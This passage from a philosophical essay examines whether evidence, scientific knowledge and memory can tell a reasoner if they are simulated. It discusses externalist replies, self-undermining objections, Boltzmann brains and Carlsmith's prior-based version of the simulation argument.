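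Thomas's example of evidence that might favour the base level is that the universe is more than 10 billion years old, and that vast expanses of it were lifeless for much of that time. Simulators who took the shortcuts that Bostrom describes would make their worlds look like this without making them so. If Ines's observer class consists only of people whose worlds really are vast and mostly lifeless, few of its members are likely to be simulated. If it also includes other people, she has further evidence that favours being unsimulated, and the class isn't admissible.

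Internalism is one way to avoid this problem. It implies that Ines's evidence is only that her world appears vast and mostly lifeless, and simulated people can have that evidence too. Thomas, who prefers externalism, warns that internalism also has difficulties, because Bayes' rule requires evidence to consist of propositions and it isn't always clear which propositions internalists have in mind.

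Thomas also suggests that an externalist can deny that Ines knows her world is vast. Suppose that appearances alone make it ten times as likely that she is simulated as that she is not, and that no simulated world is really vast. Then the probability that her world is vast, given only those appearances, is at most 1/11, or about 9%. Thomas thinks this type of situation could prevent her from knowing that her world is vast, even if it is. He calls the position defensible but admits he has no compelling argument for it.

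He concedes more in his last suggestion. Perhaps Ines, being unsimulated, is in a position to know that her world is vast, and her evidence then supports great confidence that she is unsimulated. But she can't easily tell that she is in this position, because appearances suggest that she isn't. It may be reasonable for her to adopt credences that don't match her evidence. Or she could stop believing that her world is exactly as it seems, and she would then lose the knowledge, because knowledge requires belief.

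Externalism therefore blocks Thomas's argument only if three demanding conditions hold. Ines's evidence has to include facts about her surroundings, she has to keep her knowledge of those facts despite appearances to the contrary, and her credences have to follow her evidence even though she can't tell whether she has it. Ines could then be certain that she is unsimulated. But if her simulated counterpart tried to follow the same advice, she would become just as certain and be wrong. An externalist can answer that the counterpart misapplied the advice. The theory does imply this, but neither woman can use it to check whether she is the one who made the mistake.

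### Experiences and evidence

Carlsmith separates two claims that are easy to run together. Let Q be all your experiences and E all your evidence, and take as given that you belong to a certain observer class and that a fraction x of it is simulated. The first claim is that your experiences don't favour either side:

Pr(Q | simulated) = Pr(Q | unsimulated).

The second makes the same claim about your evidence:

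Pr(E | simulated) = Pr(E | unsimulated).

Carlsmith finds it plausible that a reasoner's experiences don't indicate whether they are simulated in cases like a government's imperfect ancestor-simulations. For example, owning a shelf of twenty-first-century books doesn't suggest that the owner is simulated or that they aren't. If evidence consists only of experiences, it follows that the reasoner's evidence doesn't indicate whether they are simulated either.

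He generalises that case to a type of world with one unsimulated planet and a billion simulated ones, all equally populated, where everyone hears the same reassuring announcements. Before you consider any evidence, you are as likely to have your experiences on one of these planets as on any other. If your credence in living in such a world is 20%, then under internalism your credence in being on its unsimulated planet can be only about one in five billion.

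Externalists can accept all of this about experiences and still say that the people on the unsimulated planet have better evidence. Carlsmith considers this the most philosophically interesting way to resist. He agrees with Bostrom and Chalmers that learning you lived in such a world would defeat your evidence of real stars and hands. He also notes Thomas's point that you may have only some credence that you live in such a world. He answers that if you should think you're simulated, supposing you live in such a world, then most of whatever credence you give to living in one should go to being simulated in it. He has no finished theory of evidence that implies this, but thinks we should look for one.

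A strict externalist can deny that the supposition has this effect. If a real hand is part of Ines's evidence, then supposing that she lives in such a world only places her on its unsimulated planet. This position is hard to combine with the view that testimony can defeat her evidence. Imagine that Ines thinks there is a 50% chance that a trustworthy source will tell her tomorrow that her world is of this type. She is certain today that she is unsimulated, yet she expects that after such an announcement she ought to be almost certain of the opposite. People can foresee losing evidence, for example when they expect to forget something, but the announcement wouldn't erase any of her memories. It would only confirm something she already thought as likely as not. An externalist who lets the announcement defeat her evidence has good reason to let a serious suspicion weaken it too.

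### What Mara can claim to know

Mara remembers no contact with any world outside her room, but externalism doesn't require her to. If she is unsimulated, she is looking at a real hand now, and Weatherson thinks a person can simply see that they are material. She could know this within a minute of waking. But her science is a potential defeater, because if it gives her a serious reason to think that simulated observers are common, it also gives her a reason to distrust her eyes on this question.

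Her ignorance does let her avoid Thomas's dilemma. Her cosmology describes an old and mostly empty universe without saying that her room is in it. That description could be true of the base level even if the room were a simulation running there. To rule this out, she would need particular knowledge that the space outside this room is vast, and she has never looked outside. She can therefore place herself in an observer class whose definition omits the vastness of its members' surroundings without ignoring anything she knows.

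Whether Mara's science counts as knowledge is harder to say. Most people know that water contains hydrogen but have forgotten who told them, so forgetting a source doesn't by itself destroy knowledge. For an externalist, the answer depends on what the source was. If competent teachers taught Mara and an illness later removed her memories of the lessons, she probably still knows her physics. If somebody wrote the same claims into her brain without caring whether they were true, she may have true beliefs but no knowledge. For an internalist, she has the same evidence in both cases. The claims seem familiar and well established, and they fit together, which may justify relying on them until she has a reason to doubt them.

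Thinking about simulation might provide that reason. In *Simulation Scenarios Reply to Chalmers*, Godfrey-Smith (2025) returns to his earlier point that anyone who seriously suspects they are in a simulation must suspect that many or all of their memory traces are "cooked up". Mara's science consists entirely of memory traces. According to externalism, she knows her physics if she came by it in the right way, but this doesn't settle how confident she should be that she did.

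If she had been unlucky, she couldn't expect to find out either. According to *This is the bad case*, the orthodox view among both externalists and internalists is that people in sceptical scenarios can't know how badly off they are. Ofra Magidor argued in 2018 that externalists should abandon this view, and the paper questions whether Magidor's argument should persuade them.

### Is there a table in the room?

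The dispute so far rests on the assumption that Ines's counterpart is wrong about her hand. Chalmers, in *Structuralism as a Response to Skepticism*, argues that people in such scenarios have mostly true beliefs. He is responding to the familiar argument that we can't know that we have hands because we can't know that no demon is producing our experiences. Chalmers rejects this inference because he thinks we would have hands even if the demon existed.

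Chalmers's reason is that most claims about the external world are equivalent to claims about structure. Take Mara's belief that there is a table in the room. On a structuralist reading, it says roughly that something there holds up the lamp, resists her hand, produces certain experiences and has parts that interact in certain ways. If the room is simulated, something in the computer can have all the corresponding relations. The table then exists, and at a deeper level it is made of computation. In an earlier paper, Chalmers compared the simulation hypothesis to a theory about what lies beneath ordinary physics.

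Others have reached similar conclusions with different arguments. O. K. Bouwsma argued in 1949 that a demon's trick isn't an illusion if no human being could ever discover it. Chalmers disagrees, because the idea of an undiscoverable illusion makes sense. Hilary Putnam suggested that a lifelong brain in a vat might use the word "tree" for whatever in the machine causes its tree experiences, so that its thoughts about trees would be true. Chalmers thinks that a causal link isn't enough. The removal of oxygen may have caused chemists to talk about "phlogiston", a substance they wrongly believed burning things gave off, but the word didn't refer to the removal of oxygen or to anything else. Putnam's approach also works poorly for words like "three" and "philosopher", whose meanings don't seem to depend on the speaker's surroundings in the way that the meaning of "tree" might. A brain in a vat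 that thinks it is talking to three philosophers could therefore be wrong even if its thoughts about trees are true.

If structuralism is right, being simulated would be much less like being deceived. Mara could use the table, count her fingers and be right about both. But she would be right whether or not she was simulated, so this gives her no reason to favor either possibility. Structuralism would, however, remove one of Weatherson's reasons for thinking the odds of being simulated are low. If simulated people also see tables and have eyes, then seeing a table or having eyes can't show that a person is unsimulated. Chalmers doesn't rely on this when he answers the externalist objection, because an opponent might reject his view of simulated tables. His hologram and drug cases are meant to work without that view.

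The reply also depends on how much the simulators include. A table that the program models in detail has the structure Mara attributes to it. But if the program stores a star only as a point of light, a simulated astronomer who believes it is a distant sun is mistaken. Thomas chose the vast and lifeless universe as his example because a simulated person could more easily be wrong about distant regions of space than about her own eyes.

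## If one is simulated, is the science still a guide to the world outside?

Suppose a computer is simulating Mara's room and everything in it. Her physics may still be a good guide to the room, and correctly predict how long a dropped spoon takes to reach the floor. But the estimates of computing power that made her take simulation seriously have to be true of the world where the computer is. She has never seen that world, and if the scientists whose results she remembers also lived in the simulation, they never saw it either.

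Fabien Besnard raised this objection in a 2004 manuscript, and the physicist Max Tegmark made it again in 2014. Tegmark wrote that "the computational resources of your own (simulated) universe are irrelevant", a sentence Chalmers quotes in the *Online Appendices for Reality+*. He thinks the relevant resources are those of the universe running the simulation, about which we know essentially nothing. The objection is that the simulation argument is self-undermining, meaning that anyone who believed its conclusion would lose their grounds for its premises. The charge of selective scepticism doesn't apply to Mara, but this objection does.

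### How sure could a simulated person be?

Carlsmith states the objection in terms of credences. He uses "Comp" for the scientific claims which imply that a mature civilisation could run vast numbers of simulations. It seems plausible that if we are simulated, our evidence doesn't strongly support Comp, since Comp would have to be true of our simulators' world. But someone who relies on Comp to reach a high credence that they are simulated will find it hard to accept this.

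In his example, a reasoner has a credence of 0.99 in Comp and gives a third of that to being simulated, the share Bostrom first suggested. To be as generous as possible to the objection, the reasoner also gives the whole of the remaining 0.01 to being simulated. Their credence that they are simulated and Comp is true is 0.99 × 1/3 = 0.33, so

Cr(Comp | simulated) = 0.33 / (0.33 + 0.01) = 33/34 ≈ 0.97.

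This looks much too high. It means that if every laboratory and textbook the reasoner ever came across was part of a program, their confidence in what those textbooks imply about computers outside the program should fall only from 99% to 97%. To lower the 97% to 50% while keeping 0.99 credence in Comp, they would have to assign no more than 1/99 of that credence to being simulated, which is much less than Bostrom wants.

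The reasoner has to revise some of their credences, but there is more than one consistent way to do it. If they decide that Comp is 50% likely if they are simulated and 99% likely if they are not, they could keep their overall credence in being simulated at 34%, or they could keep their credence in being simulated given Comp at one third.

| | Carlsmith's example | Keeping 34% for being simulated | Keeping a third of Comp for being simulated |
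|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, Comp true | 33% | 17% | 24.9% |
| Simulated, Comp false | 1% | 17% | 24.9% |
| Unsimulated, Comp true | 66% | 65.3% | 49.7% |
| Unsimulated, Comp false | 0% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Total for Comp | 99% | 82% | 75% |
| Total for being simulated | 34% | 34% | 50% |

Doubting the simulators' physics can raise the credence in being simulated to 50% because the reasoner has added a large class of possibilities in which they are simulated by a world quite unlike the one they know. Both repairs include such a class, and no estimate of what planet-sized computers can do gives a reason to put 17% or 25% there. That credence has to come from what the reasoner thought likely before consulting the science. So the objection shows that the science can support only part of the belief that one is simulated, not that the belief is inconsistent.

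### Either we are simulated or we are not

Bostrom answers with a version of the reasoning by cases that Birch considered. If we are simulated, the underlying reality permits simulations and contains at least one, and his third alternative is true. If we are not simulated, we can take our evidence about computing at face value. He concludes that at least one of his three alternatives is true either way.

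The half of this reply that assumes we are simulated depends on the wording of the third alternative. In Bostrom's FAQ, it is the claim that we are almost certainly living in a simulation, which nobody would dispute if we assume that we are. In the 2003 argument, it was the claim that f, the fraction of people who are simulated, is close to 1. That doesn't follow from the assumption, since we could be simulated even if simulated people were rare. The FAQ's wording makes this half of the reply true, but it gives no reason to think that we are in a simulation.

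The argument works better if Mara is unsimulated, though she could still be wrong about computing through ordinary error. If she is unsimulated and her science is sound, one of the three alternatives holds, and indifference all but rules out the third, so she should expect simulations to be rare. This limits what she can believe without requiring her to trust her science on the supposition that she is simulated. But she still has to decide how likely it is that simulations are rare, compared with her being in one, and her science was supposed to help with that.

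Chalmers offers a related argument that we are probably simulated whether or not our evidence about computing power is heavily misleading. If it is, the most likely explanation is that we are simulated. If it isn't, the original argument still implies that we probably are.

Carlsmith doubts that simulation is the likeliest explanation of misleading evidence, because there are more ordinary ones. Neuroscientists may have underestimated by a factor of a trillion how much of the brain's activity matters to thought, or some unknown obstacle may stop anyone from building planet-sized computers. Suppose the evidence has a 5% chance of being badly wrong, and that four times out of five the cause would be an ordinary mistake like these. The possibility of misleading evidence then adds only 1 percentage point to the credence in being simulated. It would add more if the evidence were more doubtful,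 but then the reason for the doubt would matter more too. If the evidence is sound, it follows that one is probably simulated only if nothing else keeps simulated people rare, a condition that Chalmers includes in his formulation. He also concedes that the point about misleading evidence can turn the simulation argument into a case for scepticism about some scientific knowledge, though not about the external world as a whole.

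### What a simulation might reveal about its makers

In a more direct reply, Chalmers allows that Tegmark may be right about the popular version of the argument, which starts from the simulations we ourselves will create. But the version about humanlike beings in general uses our world only as evidence of what is possible, and he thinks that inference is safe, because if our world can support simulations, so can any world that contains ours.

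But as Birch said of a similar defence, simulators can make people believe in a powerful computer without running one, and nobody has built the planet-sized computers in Bostrom's estimate. A machine that performs 10^40 operations a second could run a world whose textbooks say that a planet-sized computer would perform 10^42, as long as nobody there finishes building one. Bostrom expects simulators to step in when a simulated civilisation starts to use too much computing power, or to end the simulation soon afterwards. He infers that unless the base level allows infinite computation, most civilisations may be "leaf nodes", which are simulated but never run real simulations of their own. People in a leaf node could wrongly conclude from their physics that they had an enormous capacity to simulate.

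The physicist Sean Carroll objected that, on the usual assumptions, most observers live in impoverished worlds where nobody could build many simulations. Since our world appears not to be like that, he argued, the reasoning must have gone wrong. Chalmers answers that the simulation argument is about observers with experiences like ours, which are those of a rich world. This is a fair answer to an argument about typical observers. But a simulated world that can't run simulations of its own can still look rich from inside, so looking rich is weak evidence that a world can run them.

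Simulators may mostly copy their own world, in which case simulated people could trust much of their science. Suppose Comp is certain to be true for anyone in a faithful copy and 50% likely for everyone else who is simulated. To have a credence of 33/34 in Comp, given that one is simulated, one must then be about 94% confident that one's simulation is a faithful copy. Historians might run most simulations, but so might people who enjoy inventing universes. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, points out that a person who thinks their background knowledge may be fake has also lost their basis for guessing what simulators want.

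A better reason for a simulated person to believe in powerful computers outside is that simulated people are common only where someone has the means to run them. Suppose Mara thinks it equally likely that she lives in a world with a billion simulated people for every unsimulated one, or in a world with one simulated person for every hundred unsimulated ones. By the indifference principle, she is almost certain to be simulated in the first world and has about a 1% chance of it in the second. Learning that she was simulated would raise her credence in the first world from 50% to 99%. If the second world had ten simulated people for every unsimulated one, her credence in the first would rise only to about 52%. So being simulated is evidence that the world outside has enough computing power to make simulated people reasonably common. It isn't evidence for the particular physics she believes,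 and her starting credence of 50% didn't come from that physics.

In *On whether we're living in a simulation*, Aaronson argues that a computer built by our descendants has to fit inside our universe, so any universe it simulates will presumably be smaller than ours, meaning that it takes fewer bits and operations to describe. By the same reasoning, anyone simulating us lives in a universe larger than the one we see, and so isn't our descendant. Bostrom's argument treats the universe we observe as the base level and considers the simulations it might contain. Aaronson thinks we should also consider the universes that might contain ours. He would start with a prior over where we might be in a chain of nested simulations and update it on what we observe, but he has no such prior, partly because the chain might be infinite.

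Aaronson admits there are ways around this. The simulators might share our physics and simulate most of our universe only roughly, in which case their world need not be larger than ours appears to be. Bostrom himself pictures it this way, and Aaronson finds the idea metaphysically confusing but doesn't call it impossible. He is still right that even if someone proved our physics can do things no ordinary computer can, a larger universe with the same power might be simulating ours. Findings about our own physics therefore can't by themselves put a limit on the worlds that might be simulating us.

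### A worse case: Boltzmann brains

Modern cosmology has led to a conclusion that casts much more doubt on its own evidence. In the nineteenth century, Ludwig Boltzmann explained that disorder, or entropy, nearly always increases because matter has far more disordered arrangements than ordered ones. This rule is statistical, so given enough time, a gas will occasionally fall into an ordered arrangement by chance. The probability of a fluctuation that lowers the entropy by an amount ΔS is roughly proportional to e^(−ΔS). Small departures from disorder are therefore enormously more common than large ones, and a single brain is a far smaller departure than a planet on which brains evolve. A Boltzmann brain is a freak observer of the kind Crawford discussed, formed by such a fluctuation, with false memories of an orderly past.

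Carroll (2017), in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, compares two imaginary universes, each the size of the one we can observe. Universe A lasts about 10^18 seconds, roughly the present age of ours. Universe B lasts about e^(10^122) seconds. Ordinary observers, who evolve in the aftermath of a Big Bang, are equally numerous in both, and Carroll puts their number somewhere between 10^11 and 10^124. Making a brain's worth of matter out of the thin, cold radiation of an old and empty universe lowers the entropy by about 10^66, so brains form at a rate of about e^(−10^66). In A, the expected number of Boltzmann brains is practically zero. In B it is

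e^(10^122) × e^(−10^66) ≈ e^(10^122),

because 10^66 is negligible next to 10^122. No sensible disagreement about what counts as a brain, or about how many ordinary people there will be, could make a difference to this result.

Our universe might resemble B. Astronomers discovered in 1998 that its expansion is accelerating, and the simplest explanation is that empty space has a constant energy. Such a universe would expand for ever and never quite cool to absolute zero, so fluctuations would seem to have endless time to produce brains. Carroll and two colleagues have argued that empty space would settle into a state in which nothing happens and no brains form, but other physicists dispute their reading of quantum mechanics. Space might also decay into a different state long before any brains appeared. Physicists therefore haven't settled whether the standard cosmology predicts these brains.

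If it does, evidence doesn't help in the obvious way. Carroll imagines a scientist who argues that she is no mere brain because she has arms and legs. But in universe B, most observers with arms and legs are fluctuations too. She points her telescope at the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang, but most observers who see such radiation are in fluctuations that happened to include it. She waits and looks again, expecting the radiation to have vanished if it was only an accident, and it is still there. Yet most observers who remember waiting and looking again are fluctuations with that memory. The philosopher Huw Price made the general point in *The Thermodynamic Arrow* (2004) that, on Boltzmann's way of measuring probability, fake records and memories are much more likely to arise than the events they appear to record.

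### Does instability give a reason to disbelieve?

Carroll concludes that theories of this sort are cognitively unstable, a term he takes from the philosopher David Albert. A cosmologist who came to believe she was probably a fluctuation would have to regard her knowledge of physics as an accident, but that knowledge was her only reason for the belief. Such a theory can't be both true and justifiably believed. Carroll doesn't claim to have evidence against it, but he advises setting its prior at or very near zero, if only on pragmatic grounds, and looking for a better cosmology.

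Page (2017), in *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay*, agrees about the instability but thinks ordinary Bayesian reasoning is enough to rule these theories out. The simplest argument of this kind is that almost no observers in universe B are ordinary, so if we are ordinary observers, our existence is strong evidence for A. Carroll worries that this argument assumes we aren't fluctuations, which is the point in question. He also worries that it treats us as a random sample of all observers, which can give strange results. In an example from the physicists James Hartle and Mark Srednicki, Jupiter has a 50% chance of having a trillion intelligent creatures. If we reason as if we were equally likely to be any intelligent creature in the solar system, the fact that we are human lowers that chance to below 1%, even though no one has checked Jupiter for life.

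The philosopher Sinan Dogramaci argued in 2020 against the statistical step from "most observers with experiences like mine are Boltzmann brains" to "I am probably one". The principle of total evidence requires people to reason from everything they know, and he thinks that it blocks this step. The statistic comes from cosmology, which rests on telescope observations made by people who grew up on a planet. Anyone who keeps the statistic but drops the people and telescopes is using part of the evidence to dismiss the rest. This argument resembles Birch's complaint about simulation and has a similar weakness, because the theory that the evidence supports gives the cosmologist a reason to distrust that evidence.

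Chalmers thinks she can then go back to believing that she is an ordinary person. Once she gives up the physics, nothing supports the hypothesis that she is a Boltzmann brain, and it is as improbable as it was to begin with. Godfrey-Smith rejects this last step. He argues that if we have good reason to think Boltzmann brains are physically likely, we also have reason to think that many minds are now following Chalmers's reassuring reasoning to the wrong answer.

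Suppose Mara finds a folder of scientific papers in the table drawer. They agree with one another and seem trustworthy, until she reaches a history of the folder, which says that a machine printed all its contents by stringing words together at random. If that is true, the history is random too, and gives her no reason to believe it. But she can't ignore it and trust the whole folder as before, because if every paper were reliable, this one would be, and then none of them would be. She gives up the fewest beliefs by concluding that the history is wrong and the other papers are sound, and she is entitled to conclude this to the extent that she already had reason to trust the folder. The contradiction doesn't prove that no such machine exists.

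Instability therefore supports a weaker conclusion than Carroll and Chalmers draw from it. It rules out being confident in the theory because of the evidence. It also shows that a cosmology full of Boltzmann brains must be faulty if our observations are sound, so cosmologists are justified in looking for the fault in the theory first. Whether to go further and disbelieve the hypothesis, or to suspend judgement about it, depends on how probable it was before considering any of the physics. Carroll decides on a near-zero prior, which instability does not require.

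The simulation argument is much less unstable. A Boltzmann brain forms by random fluctuation, so it has no reason to expect its memories to match the world. A simulated person's memories come from a designer or a designed program, and may match the outside world quite well if the designers wanted a copy of their past. The reasoner in the table could therefore assign 50% to Comp, given that they are simulated, without undermining the rest of their beliefs. A person who was certain that simulators always invent their physics would be in nearly the same position as the cosmologist, at least about the world outside. Godfrey-Smith argues that if Carroll's move ruled out Boltzmann brains, it would also defeat Chalmers's simulation argument. That goes too far if simulated science is often sound, but it is a fair warning against using instability to reject one hypothesis while ignoring it in the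 other.

### Trusting memory

Godfrey-Smith thinks sceptical doubt should extend to memory, and that most discussions of scepticism evade this by doubting only what is outside one's head at the moment. Someone who suspends belief in the table should also suspend belief in having spent the morning thinking about it. They would be left with perhaps half a second of impressions and some unfinished trains of thought, and couldn't be sure they had carried the 2 in a sum a moment ago. His example is the film *Dark City*, in which the inhabitants' memories are rewritten in something like an alien experiment. If there are human simulators, he says, they are as likely to tamper with our memories of our own lives as to do anything else.

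Susanna Rinard uses this to argue against scepticism. She argues that doubt about the external world leads to doubt about any reasoning too long to take in at once, including the sceptic's own. Godfrey-Smith is more pessimistic. He thinks nobody can reason their way out of such doubt, because trying to rebuild knowledge from what is certain at this instant fails. He would rather keep our present picture of the world and ask, by ordinary standards, whether it predicts large numbers of deceived minds, and he doubts that it does.

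Physics may not be able to justify trust in memory without already assuming it. On the usual account, memories and photographs are reliable because the universe began in a highly ordered state and has become more disordered since. But *Why you do not need to worry about the standard argument* (2024) points out that we learned that entropy increases by studying records of the past, and that one can ask how we know these records are real and not the products of a fluctuation. The paper claims that the standard case for Boltzmann brains contradicts itself. Wolpert, Rovelli and Scharnhorst (2025), in *Disentangling Boltzmann Brains, the Time-Asymmetry of Memory, and the Second Law*, warn that hidden dependencies of this kind easily lead to circular reasoning, and that they extend even to Bayesian arguments for the reliability of experimental data.

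Anyone who calculates how the universe's entropy changes over time must fix its value at some moment. Fixing only its present value makes it likely that the present order is a fluctuation and that our records are false. Fixing a low value at the Big Bang gives the familiar history, in which the records are mostly true. Wolpert and colleagues argue that the choice of moment is arbitrary in both calculations, and that in this respect the Boltzmann brain hypothesis is no more or less legitimate than the second law of thermodynamics. If they are right, one can't use physics to choose between the two accounts without already trusting some of one's records, so the reliability of memory has to be among one's starting assumptions.

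A more drastic response is to deny that there is any fact about which observer one is. In *Realism about the external world*, McQueen and Müller (2026) debate algorithmic idealism, which one of them defends and the other rejects. On this view, a person at a given moment is just a pattern of information that is not located in any world. The chance of having a particular experience next is whatever an ideal method of induction would predict from that pattern alone. If an ordinary person and a Boltzmann brain share a pattern, there is no fact about which of them one is, so the number of Boltzmann brains doesn't matter. A serious drawback is that the external world becomes something that emerges from these patterns and not the place where people live. The view also treats a person's apparent memories as data for induction, whatever produced them.

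Mara knows her science only from memory, so she is closer to Godfrey-Smith's half-second than most people are. But she can time a falling shoe, or swing the lamp by its cord and check whether a cord four times as long takes twice as long to swing. If the physics she remembers keeps predicting the results correctly, it would be an extraordinary coincidence for her memories to have nothing to do with the room. She has to trust her memory of the last few minutes to draw this conclusion, but she has to trust that much to reason about anything, including whether she is simulated.

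Such tests show only that her physics describes the room. A simulated room that followed the same laws would pass them all, whatever the laws were outside the simulation. Mara can therefore keep using her science to predict what the lamp will do, and suspend judgement about how much of it is true outside. She needn't dismiss the thought that she is simulated just because it weakens the argument that led her to it. But she can't treat 10^42 operations a second as a measurement of her simulators' computing power, and without that figure she has to ask how likely such simulators seemed before she relied on any physics.

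## Must one start from beliefs formed before any knowledge of the world?

If Mara can't rely on her physics when she asks about a world outside the room, she may have to set it aside and start from what was reasonable to believe before she knew anything. People with ordinary memories also have to decide how much of their knowledge to set aside, and philosophers have given three answers.

### Something, everything or nothing

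Birch reads Bostrom as setting aside only particular knowledge. On this reading, you still rely on science, but not on what you know about your own body and surroundings, and you use the share of simulated observers to set your credence that you are simulated. This puts you in Mara's position by choice and invites the charge of selective scepticism.

Carlsmith asks which credences would be reasonable before any observation, including those of science, and then conditionalizes on all of a person's evidence. He credits the central idea to Katja Grace, a researcher with whom he discussed the subject at length. His method sets aside more than Bostrom's at first, but it ends up using all your evidence, so you don't have to show that anything left out makes no difference. It does require showing that the starting credences were reasonable, which may be just as hard.

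The remaining answer is to set aside none of one's knowledge of the world. Birch's defence of our ordinary evidence about our bodies suggests this answer, as does Crawford's refusal, in *Freak Observers and the Simulation Argument*, to draw a conclusion about himself from large numbers of simulated people.

A long tradition in philosophy supports this stubbornness. G. E. Moore offered his two hands as proof of an external world, and philosophers now call a fact "Moorean" if it is at least as certain as any philosophical argument against it. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz would count many facts about material objects and other people as Moorean, but probably not claims to know them. He thinks "I know that here is a hand" is less certain than "here is a hand", which is about as certain as anything outside logic.

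If Chalmers is right, a simulated person may also have hands, so you can be as sure of your hands as Moore was of his and still wonder whether they are simulated. To answer the simulation argument with this kind of certainty, you would have to be equally sure that no computer is simulating them. That is a theory about what hands are ultimately made of, and it looks much less like a Moorean fact.

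### A quiz before birth

Carlsmith first presented his answer as a story in an informal version of the argument, which he put online in 2022 and later rewrote for his thesis. You are in heaven, waiting to be born, and have observed nothing yet. A guardian angel called Bertha describes a world with one unsimulated twenty-first century and one simulated version of it. The simulation is very realistic but imperfect, and both versions have the same number of people. She shows you a photograph of a bookshelf and asks you to suppose that someone called Joe will see it somewhere in that world. The question is whether Joe is much more likely to see it in the unsimulated century than in the simulated one.

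The books look like ordinary twenty-first-century books, and nothing about them suggests either place. You answer that the two places are about equally likely, and Bertha tells you to make sure your prior reflects this.

You are then born as Joe and forget the conversation. As you grow up, you draw a map of the world, starting with what you can see around you. One day the president of a stable world government announces that the government will run exactly one ancestor-simulation, and that the contents of people's bookshelves will be lost to history by then. On your map, you add the simulation to the future and note that it doesn't contain your bookshelf. You conclude, with relief, that you can't be in it.

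You are about to give your own map 70% credence when Bertha reappears and draws a second map, one you hadn't considered. She copies your house, your friends and your books exactly, but puts a dotted line around them and labels them "ancestor simulation". She adds an unsimulated twenty-first century in their past. Before you were born, you thought a world like hers was as likely as one like yours, and everything you have observed since fits both equally well. So you should give them equal credence, at most 50% each.

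### The same quiz with nine simulations

Suppose instead that the world contains one unsimulated history and nine simulated ones, all with the same number of people. Let A be the possible world in which Joe's bookshelf is in the unsimulated history, and B1 to B9 the possible worlds in which it is in the first to ninth simulations. If the bookshelf is equally likely to be in each history, all ten possible worlds have the same prior probability, p.

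Let E be everything that Joe observes. Each of the ten worlds contains these observations exactly once, and none makes them likelier than the others do. By Bayes' rule,

Cr(A | E) = p × Pr(E | A) / Pr(E),

and the calculation for each of B1 to B9 gives the same result. Call that result q. At most one of the ten worlds is the real one, so their credences can't add up to more than 1. Therefore 10q ≤ 1, and q is at most 10%.

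Joe can give 10% to A only if he is certain that he lives in one of these ten worlds. If he gives 5% to A, he must also give 5% to each of B1 to B9, so he must be at least 45% confident that he is simulated.

| Credence in A (Joe unsimulated, nine simulations elsewhere) | Credence in B1 to B9 together (Joe simulated) | Left for all other kinds of world |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 0% |
| 5% | 45% | 50% |
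| 1% | 9% | 90% |

The ceiling applies only to being at the base level of a world with nine simulations. In the last row, Joe could give the remaining 90% to worlds without simulations, which would make him 91% confident that he was unsimulated. For N simulated histories the ceiling is 1 / (N + 1), so with a billion his credence in A could be at most about one in a billion.

The calculation moves from "these observations occur in all ten worlds" to "I, who am making them, should treat the ten alike". A simpler case supports that step. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates one person in a red jacket and nine in blue, and if it lands tails, one in blue and nine in red. You wake up in a red jacket. Your credence in heads should be

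(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 10%.

There is one red jacket if the coin lands heads and nine if it lands tails, just as Joe's bookshelf could appear in one unsimulated history or nine simulated ones. The main rival theories of anthropic reasoning agree on the 10%, because the coin doesn't affect how many people there are.

### What the map-maker got wrong

Joe felt safe because, on his map, nobody in a simulation has his books. That doesn't make it impossible for a simulated person to own them. Carlsmith warns against confusing how often simulated people in the world on the map have an experience with how likely it was, beforehand, that a simulated person would have it. On Bertha's map, somebody in a simulation has the books and nobody at the base level does, so Joe can't use the frequencies on one map to decide which map is right.

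This mistake is different from Dr Evil's. Dr Evil knows what his world is like but can't tell which of two people he is. Joe doesn't know which of two maps is accurate, though he can immediately find himself on either, because each shows only one person with his books. So Bertha's argument doesn't require two people with the same or even similar experiences to live in the same world. But it loses the protection from the box-factory paradox that Bostrom claimed for his principle, because Bertha's questions are about what the world is like.

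*Against Self-Location* (2024) helps to separate the two kinds of question. It responds to an argument that starts from a case where you may be certain that you aren't simulated, and moves through a series of very similar cases towards a general principle of indifference. The paper replies that "I am certain that I am not simulated" has two meanings. It can mean "I am one of the unsimulated members of my class", which is a self-locating belief, or "experiences like mine are incompatible with being simulated", which someone could assess impersonally, from hypotheses about what simulated beings can experience. Two cases may look alike on the first reading but quite different on the second.

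Bertha's questions are also mostly impersonal, since she asks where a bookshelf is and never who you are. So a philosopher who distrusts self-locating credences would still have to answer her. But her method fails if all ten people have exactly the same books and experiences, because there is then only one map and the question is again who Joe is.

### The argument without the angel

The thesis replaces the story with two conditions on an observer class, such as people who seem to live early in their civilisation's history. The first is the indifference principle, applied to someone who knows only the value of f and that they belong to the class. The second, which Carlsmith calls No update, is that the rest of that person's evidence, E, is equally likely whether or not they are simulated.

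If you know that you belong to the class, Bayes' rule gives these odds:

Cr(simulated | E, f = x) / Cr(unsimulated | E, f = x) = [x / (1 − x)] × [Pr(E | simulated, f = x) / Pr(E | unsimulated, f = x)].

If you don't update, the last fraction equals 1, so your final odds are x to 1 − x and your credence in being simulated is still x, as admissibility requires. If f is close to 1, you should be almost certain that you are simulated. So whatever you think of f, you must be almost certain that either f isn't close to 1 or you are simulated.

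This derivation uses none of the claims about brains, planets or operations per second that Bostrom needed to reach his three alternatives. The extinction of civilisations and their lack of interest in simulations are then two of many possible reasons why f might not be close to 1. The objections from selective scepticism and self-undermining apply to people who are confident about computing outside their own world, and this argument doesn't require that confidence.

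Someone who sets everything aside still needs a view about what counts as evidence. Bertha counts only how things look to Joe, and his surroundings look the same on both maps. An externalist who thinks that Joe's evidence includes real stars or unsimulated hands can say that Bertha's map doesn't fit that evidence. Setting everything aside therefore doesn't settle the dispute about Ines's hand, which is about what evidence to add back afterwards.

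Carlsmith divides simulation arguments into "Type 1" and "Type 2" both online and in the thesis, but he defines the types differently. Online, a Type 1 argument tries to show that you can't find yourself on your own map, and a Type 2 argument tries to show that you should take other, similar maps seriously. In the thesis, a Type 1 argument treats claims about computing power as likely, and a Type 2 argument doesn't. An argument about exact duplicates that made no claim about computing would therefore be Type 1 by the online definition and Type 2 by the thesis definition. The terms "arguments from computing power" and "arguments from priors over similar worlds" are safer.

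### What makes two worlds similar?

Joe's map and Bertha's both show one unsimulated history and one imperfect simulated copy, and they differ only in where the bookshelf is. The argument requires comparable priors for worlds that are similar in this way, not for every pair of worlds that would produce the same experiences.

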